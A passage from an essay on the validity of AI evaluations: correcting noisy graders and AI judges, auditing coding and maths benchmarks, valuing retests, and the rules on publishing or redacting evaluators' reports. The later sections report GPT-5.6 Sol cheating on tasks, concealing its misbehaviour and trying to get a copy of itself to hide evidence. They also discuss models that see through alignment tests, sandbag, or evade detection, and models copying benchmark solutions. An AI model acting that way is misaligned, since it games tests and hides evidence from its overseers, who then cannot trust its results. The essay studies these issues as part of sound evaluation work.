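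The same approach gives an impossible result for SWE-bench Pro. The engineers judged 482 tasks, or 66 per cent, to be sound. If the broken tasks rejected every correct answer, the best published score, 80.3 per cent, would imply a true rate of 122 per cent. The model must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken, but they named weak tests as the main problem in only about 69 of the broken tasks. The model may have guessed what some of the other tests required, it may have found the answers, or the engineers may have been too harsh. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another organisation, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

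### Uncertainty about the grader

In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly. People have to mark a sample of answers by hand and compare their marks with the grader's. Lee and colleagues use this formula for the variance of the corrected score, the square of its standard error:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n tasks and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity s₀ comes from m₀ wrong answers marked by hand, and the sensitivity s₁ from m₁ correct ones. The table applies the formula to the 70 per cent score, with 500 tasks and a sensitivity of 0.84.

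| Treatment of the grader | Result, with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| Assume it is perfect | 70% ± 4 |
| Correct for error rates known exactly | 82% ± 5 |
| Correct for rates estimated from 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers | 82% ± 6 |
| Correct for rates estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers | 82% ± 9 |

The narrowest interval misses the true value. Adding more tasks doesn't help much, because with 200 hand-marked answers the uncertainty would stay at about 7.5 points however many tasks the benchmark had. Choosing which answers to mark helps more. Nearly all of the grader's contribution to the uncertainty here comes from its sensitivity, so the markers should spend most of their time on correct answers. Splitting the 200 roughly four to one in favour of correct answers would narrow the interval to about 8 points.

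When a grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to one, it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the formula's denominator is zero. The grader's reports then carry no information, like those of the unreliable instrument in the first section.

### AI models as judges

Developers often have a second AI model mark essays and advice, which no program can test. Lee and colleagues tried their correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and compared its verdicts with the votes. Its raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models. Correcting them with a tenth of the human votes removed nearly all the bias. The 95 per cent intervals then contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

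A developer who pays people to mark answers could use their marks directly, without an AI judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth having. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even then it helps only when the true score is not too close to 0 or 100 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

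Their correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. If so, a developer can measure them once and reuse them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can fail when a judge marks one model's answers less accurately than another's. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49.

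Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. A different method starts from human marks on each model's answers and uses the judge only to reduce noise. It correctly identified which model was ahead, but it put the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true figure.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when the values are low or differ between models. In the biology example, the values were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning. The check failed on mathematics questions, where the values were higher and did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction gave one model a confident lead over another that was practically equal.

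Contamination creates the same problem for coding tests. A model that has memorised which function name the tests expect will have more of its correct answers accepted. Suppose two models both score 70 per cent, and the tests reject 95 per cent of wrong answers from each. The tests accept 84 per cent of the first model's correct answers and 93 per cent of the second's, because the second was trained on some of the tasks. The first model's true success rate is then 82 per cent, and the second's is 74 per cent.

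Errors by the judge matter most when the score decides whether a model is safe enough. Suppose a judge reports harmful failures in 2 per cent of answers and never raises a false alarm. The true rate is 4 per cent if the judge catches half of all failures, and 5.7 per cent if it catches only 35 per cent. A developer who doesn't know which is right can't tell whether the model is within a limit of 5 per cent. Rodrigues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, proposes a test for such cases that sets a stricter pass mark to allow for uncertainty about the judge, and so limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model.

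### What becomes of the old scores

The formula also shows which comparisons survive a correction. If the grader treats two models alike, then

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. If a benchmark accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a true gap of 20 points would look like 12. This fits Epoch's finding that the rankings barely changed. Claims about what models can do in absolute terms, however, are no longer reliable. That matters for safety, because a faulty benchmark can make a model look less capable than it is, and OpenAI says it uses such results in its decisions about releasing models.

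Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable, so old scores need updating after a correction. How much work that takes depends on the fault. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of FrontierMath's hardest problems. One was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the models' stored answers. The other was in the problem's wording, so the models had to try it again, and Epoch reran only those that had scored above 10 per cent. Weaker models may have missed credit they would have earned, though one problem in 48 changes a score by only about two percentage points.

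Correcting 135 problems requires far more reruns. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a notice in which Epoch says it had rescored a selection of notable models. Epoch has kept the old version online, marked "old", so readers can still find the test behind an earlier claim.

OpenAI was probably right to retire SWE-bench Verified. It could have removed the 82 faulty tasks and rescored models on the other 418, but the solutions would still have been in the models' training data. FrontierMath's problems, by contrast, were mostly private and could be repaired. The case for abandoning SWE-bench Pro is weaker, because OpenAI found much less contamination there and several hundred of its tasks seem sound.

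### Audits that examine only failures

OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model had failed, so it could find tests that were too strict, but tasks with tests that were too weak would mostly be among those that models passed. The second audit also looked for weak tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the AI agents in only 4.1 per cent, so weak tests seem to be easy to miss.

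To see the effect, suppose a benchmark has 380 sound tasks, 80 that reject every answer and 40 that accept every answer.

| | Model that solves 80% of sound tasks | Model that solves 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 500 tasks | 69% | 23% |
| After removing only the 80 strict tasks | 82% | 28% |
| After removing all 120 faulty tasks | 80% | 20% |

The one-sided audit brings the stronger model's score close to the truth but moves the weaker model's score further from it. An audit based on one model's failures can also favour that model, because it removes the faulty tasks that model failed and keeps those that only its rivals failed. Choosing tasks at random, or adding a random sample of the tasks the model passed, would avoid both problems.

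A developer that audits a benchmark on which it is ranked has an interest in finding faulty tasks that lowered its score. It also has the models, the records of their attempts and the money for hundreds of expert reviews. OpenAI's audits deserve some trust because the company published evidence against its own model, criticised a benchmark it had assembled and withdrew advice it had given five months earlier. But OpenAI still chose which tasks to examine, and it would be better if an organisation with no model in the ranking chose them.

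Epoch has no model to promote, but OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch admits that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this, and that it should have been more open with them. OpenAI also has the solutions to 28 of the 48 hardest private problems in the old version, while Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself, so comparing results on the two sets gives a check for contamination. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Access to the solutions doesn't seem to have helped, though eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

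*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a later Epoch benchmark, made up of unsolved problems, that needs no answers on file. Models submit proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The program should almost never accept a faulty proof, but it would accept a sound proof of a statement that doesn't match the original problem. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean. Epoch says its staff are not experts in the language and is looking for specialists to check the translations.

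## Comparing the cases and choosing whether to publish, withhold or retest

Epoch could settle most of its doubts about FrontierMath by reviewing the problems one at a time. Few of the other teams had such a direct check, and OPERA ran its decisive check only after announcing its result.

| Case | What people doubted | Independent check | What the team released | What settled it, or still could |
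|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA's neutrinos | The timing | Partial: LVD and ICARUS | The reading, with a call for other measurements | Measuring the fibre again |
| Weber's gravitational waves | The bars and the analysis | Other groups' bars, most of a different design | Claims of detection | Errors in the program and the clock times, and null results elsewhere |
| The Hubble constant | Either method, or the cosmological model | Several, some with common calibrations | Every value, with its stated error | Unsettled; more methods with separate calibrations could help |
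| Bem's precognition | The methods of a whole field | Other laboratories | All nine experiments | Large replications on a plan that both sides had approved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | The scoring of attempts that involved cheating | Partial: other benchmarks | Three figures and a warning | Unsettled; METR could close the loopholes and test again |
| Claude Opus 4.6's alignment | Whether the model behaved normally under test | Partial: tests by Anthropic and the UK institute | A preliminary finding but no verdict | Unsettled; measuring the effect of awareness could help |
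| Coding and mathematics benchmarks | The hidden tests and the answers on file | Expert reviewers | Audits, withdrawn recommendations and a corrected version | Reviewing each task |

Early publication lets outsiders find a mistake if the fault is in what the team releases, but teams often defend it by saying that outsiders will find any mistake. Weber sent out a copy of a data tape, and Douglass used it to find the programming error. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are public, so an outsider could audit them. But nobody could have found OPERA's loose connector by reading its preprint. Outsiders can partly check the doubt about Opus 4.6. They can change a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but only its developer can suppress the patterns inside the network.

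The amount of work a retest required also varied greatly. OPERA needed to send pulses of light through two fibres that were already in place, while the Transparent Psi Project needed at least 37,836 trials. A deadline can make even a modest retest difficult. Apollo would have needed more time to assess Opus 4.6 than Anthropic left before the release.

For OPERA, a false alarm was the worse error. Two physicists lost their positions because of it, whereas waiting a few more months to announce the result would have harmed nobody. In a safety test, a miss is usually worse, because people may go on to use a dangerous model. For a benchmark, either error can be worse, depending on whether a developer uses it to compare models or to judge how dangerous they are.

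### What a retest is worth

These differences can all go into one calculation. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) explain that the value of information is the amount by which a measurement made before a decision is expected to reduce the cost of that decision. Subtracting the price of the measurement gives its net value. The idea goes back to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. In the paper's engineering examples, such as an unstable slope, the choice is between doing nothing and removing the danger completely.

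Suppose a sensor's alarm indicates that a hillside above a road is about to slip. As in the running example, the prior probability of a slip is 0.01, the sensor has a 0.9 chance of being reliable, and a broken sensor gives an alarm half the time. Closing the road means a loss of 1, and a landslide on an open road means a loss of 10. The alarm raises the probability of a slip to 0.16, so leaving the road open has an expected loss of 1.6. If the road's managers have to decide now, they should close it, although the hillside is probably sound.

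They could take a second reading first. A second alarm would lead them to close the road, at a cost of 1. If the second reading is negative, the probability returns to 0.01 and they can leave the road open, at an expected cost of 0.1. So the expected cost of retesting is

(chance of a second alarm × 1) + (chance of a negative × 0.1)

| Option | Chance of a second alarm | Probability of a slip after a second alarm | Expected cost |
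|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the road open | – | – | 1.61 |
| Close it at once | – | – | 1 |
| Retest with the same sensor | 58% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Retest with an independent sensor | 19% | 0.785 | 0.28 |

A retest is therefore worth up to 0.38 with the same sensor and 0.72 with an independent one, minus its cost and any harm from the delay. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.84, so the independent sensor provides most of the value that any measurement could. It is worth more than the same sensor because it is much less likely to repeat a false alarm, which would lead to closing the road unnecessarily.

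The figure for retesting with the same sensor assumes that a broken sensor gives random readings. If it always gives the same answer, the retest is worth nothing, and it would be better to check the sensor on a hillside known to be stable. This check brings the expected cost down to 0.24, slightly below the figure for a second sensor, and may be much cheaper than using one.

Waiting to retest is risky if the hillside could slip before the second reading. Retesting with the same sensor is not worthwhile if a real landslide has more than a 27 per cent chance of striking during the wait. With an independent sensor, the limit is 53 per cent. But the managers can often avoid this risk by closing the road while they retest. If the temporary closure costs 0.1, closing the road and retesting with an independent sensor costs about 0.38 in total, well below the cost of closing the road for good.

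A retest has no value if its result can't change the decision. If a landslide would cost more than 100, even a probability of 0.01 would justify closing the road, so the managers should close it whatever the second reading is. If a landslide would cost less than about 3.7, a second alarm from the same sensor wouldn't justify closure either. Friedli and colleagues point out that simulating many possible results, the usual way to estimate a retest's value, works poorly when few of those results would change the decision.

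Apollo faced this kind of problem with Opus 4.6. In the earlier alignment-test example, a clean result left a 2.8 per cent chance of misalignment, because the model had an even chance of seeing through the test. Suppose releasing a misaligned model means a loss of 100 and holding the model back means a loss of 1. Release then has an expected loss of 2.8, so the developer should hold the model back. More runs of the same test could never bring the probability below 2.6 per cent, so the developer would hold the model back whatever they showed. But finding out whether the model sees through the test could change the decision, and would be worth up to 0.23 on the same scale. Apollo was therefore right to ask for further experiments rather than more runs of the same test.

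### Acting on a result and asserting it

The road's managers can close it because the probability of a landslide is above one in ten, and still truthfully say that a landslide is unlikely. A decision to act on a result doesn't settle what to publish about it.

Publishing can also take several forms. Epoch warned users about the errors in FrontierMath a month before it had corrected scores to offer. The warning took little effort, and anyone relying on the old scores could use it at once. OPERA published its reading and its method without claiming to have overturned relativity. Weber published a conclusion, so he had to defend it when others failed to find his signals.

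In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide how much is enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. In the landslide example, the one-in-ten threshold for closing the road comes entirely from the two costs.

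Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. The same batch of vaccine might be for children or for animals, and no single decision to accept it as safe would suit both. The hillside raises the same problem. A railway that would lose 50 in a landslide should stop its trains if the probability is above 1 in 50, while a farmer who would lose 2 should act only if it is above 1 in 2. Both can use the figure of 0.16, but an announcement that the hillside is "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them.

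Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 0.16, he would say, a scientist must first accept that 0.16 is the right figure. In the example, that figure depends on how often a broken sensor gives an alarm. If it did so one time in twenty instead of half the time, the probability would be 0.65, and the farmer should act too. So somebody has to decide how carefully to check the estimate, and that decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

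In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed how early such choices begin. One of her cases is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about which contained malignant tumours. Calling a doubtful slide malignant risks regulating a chemical too strictly, while calling it benign risks exposing people to harm, and a reader who receives only the final count can't undo those choices.

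METR faced the same kind of choice when it decided how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It followed Jeffrey's advice as far as it could by publishing the result under each counting rule, so readers with different worries could choose different figures. It still had to decide which attempts were cheating. Jeffrey's advice therefore leaves fewer value judgements hidden in a single number, but doesn't remove them from science.

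### Publishing what one does not believe

Many of OPERA's members doubted that neutrinos could travel faster than light, and some of them signed the preprint anyway. In *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021), Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright defend this sort of conduct. In ordinary conversation we expect people to believe what they assert and to have good reason for it, but Dang and Bright argue that the main claims of scientific papers need not meet this standard. They use the early work of the physicist William Bragg to show that successful science has not always met it. They also argue that a field makes progress partly because people put forward ideas that the evidence doesn't yet favour, which other researchers can then test.

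On this view, the bar-detector groups in Frascati and Perth did nothing wrong when they published suggestive coincidences and let other physicists judge them. The argument depends on readers knowing that a paper's conclusion is provisional and being able to check it, which was mostly true of physicists reading about gravitational waves.

A safety verdict reaches a different audience. A developer may release a model because of it, and the public can't repeat the test. They take the verdict as testimony, as a patient takes a doctor's word that a scan is clear. Dang and Bright's permission therefore doesn't extend easily to an evaluator who declares a model safe while doubting that verdict. It does cover an evaluator who publishes doubtful data and explains the doubt, because that gives other researchers something to test.

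False reassurance can do harm even if every word of a report is true. If Apollo had announced only its preliminary finding, a reader who assumed the test was good would have released the model, given the costs used above, while a reader who knew the test might miss what it was meant to detect would have held it back.

A fall in detected misbehaviour can come from a better model or a less sensitive test, and the count alone can't show which. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection.

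Withholding a report misleads people when the decision to withhold depends on the result. Suppose 5 per cent of models have a serious hazard, outside evaluators examine half of all models and always find the hazard, and developers block half of the unfavourable reports. A model with no report then has a 7.3 per cent chance of being hazardous, only slightly above 5 per cent, because evaluators never examined most of the unreported models. If evaluators announced every assessment when it began and no report followed, people in this example would know that the model was hazardous. In practice, they would at least have reason to ask questions. Registered reports protect psychology from missing results in much the same way.

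Even without pressure from a developer, evaluators may also publish doubtful alarms but withhold doubtful clean results, because missing a problem seems worse than raising a false alarm. These errors do different amounts of harm, which justifies acting differently after an alarm than after a clean result. But if only the alarms are published, readers will overestimate how often tests find problems. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before the test what they will publish in each case.

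### Who can block a report

These norms assume that the people who made the measurement can publish it. OPERA's members voted on their preprint, and nobody outside the collaboration could stop them. But an evaluator that tests a company's unreleased model works under a contract, which may limit what it can publish.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note about its independence. METR had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

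METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been alarming and OpenAI had not made them public, it could have used that right to stop METR from publishing any conclusion based on them.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had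 worked with before would control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic set out its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

- evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish;
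- those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly dispute;
- those at the highest level, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. The lowest level of freedom to publish includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. So an evaluator has the weakest right to publish at the start of the relationship, when the company has the most say over whether it continues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does list independence as something an evaluator needs, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company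 they examine.

### METR's redacted study of Anthropic

METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began before these terms, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions but not most of its key evidence. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

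METR published unwelcome findings despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day, agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had also published a review arguing that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

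Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and so increase the risk METR was warning about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

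The safety argument is serious. It takes into account the harm publication can do, as the landslide calculation does for closing a road. But it is a better reason for removing a recipe than for removing most of the key evidence. Readers also can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for commercial reasons, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

Ajeya Cotra had made the case against such redactions six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She works at METR but was writing for herself. She argues that outsiders should have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can learn from it, scientists outside the industry can reach their own conclusions, and everyone can see which evaluators do good work. An evaluator that publishes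 only a verdict could be careless, or too friendly to the company, without anyone noticing.

Her argument applies strongly to the November study, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence have to treat METR itself as the instrument and judge its reliability from its record. Redaction would matter less if the evidence were clear, since any competent evaluator would probably have read it the same way.

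Some people could still check the evidence even if it is withheld from the general public. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says lawmakers should want to see the full report. That would avoid giving competitors a recipe unless the report leaked, but the public would still have to rely on someone else's judgement.

A statement about redactions can also reassure readers about what they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

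### What official rules require about a test's validity

Laws and official guidance require developers to document their tests, but mostly let developers decide how much to tell the public about a test's weaknesses.

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. For models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Annex XI requires developers to describe the evaluations and their results in detail, including the criteria, the measures and the method for identifying limitations. Developers must keep this documentation for regulators but don't have to publish it.

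The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals with validity more directly. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to run evaluations that are internally valid, meaning that the result doesn't come from a flaw in the test, and externally valid, meaning that the result holds outside the test. They also agree to make their evaluations reproducible and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Tests that fully met these terms would address most of the doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6.

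The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also voluntary. It calls for organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results apply beyond the test conditions, and record any risks that they can't or won't measure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, binding since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no standard for a valid test, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

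None of these documents seems to require a developer to publish an estimate of how often its test would miss the hazard it is meant to detect. A reader would need that estimate to judge how far to trust a clean result.

Evaluators have their own standards, which bind a developer only if it agrees to them. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Cotra would go further, though she admits that evaluators can never publish all their evidence. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents included an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code.
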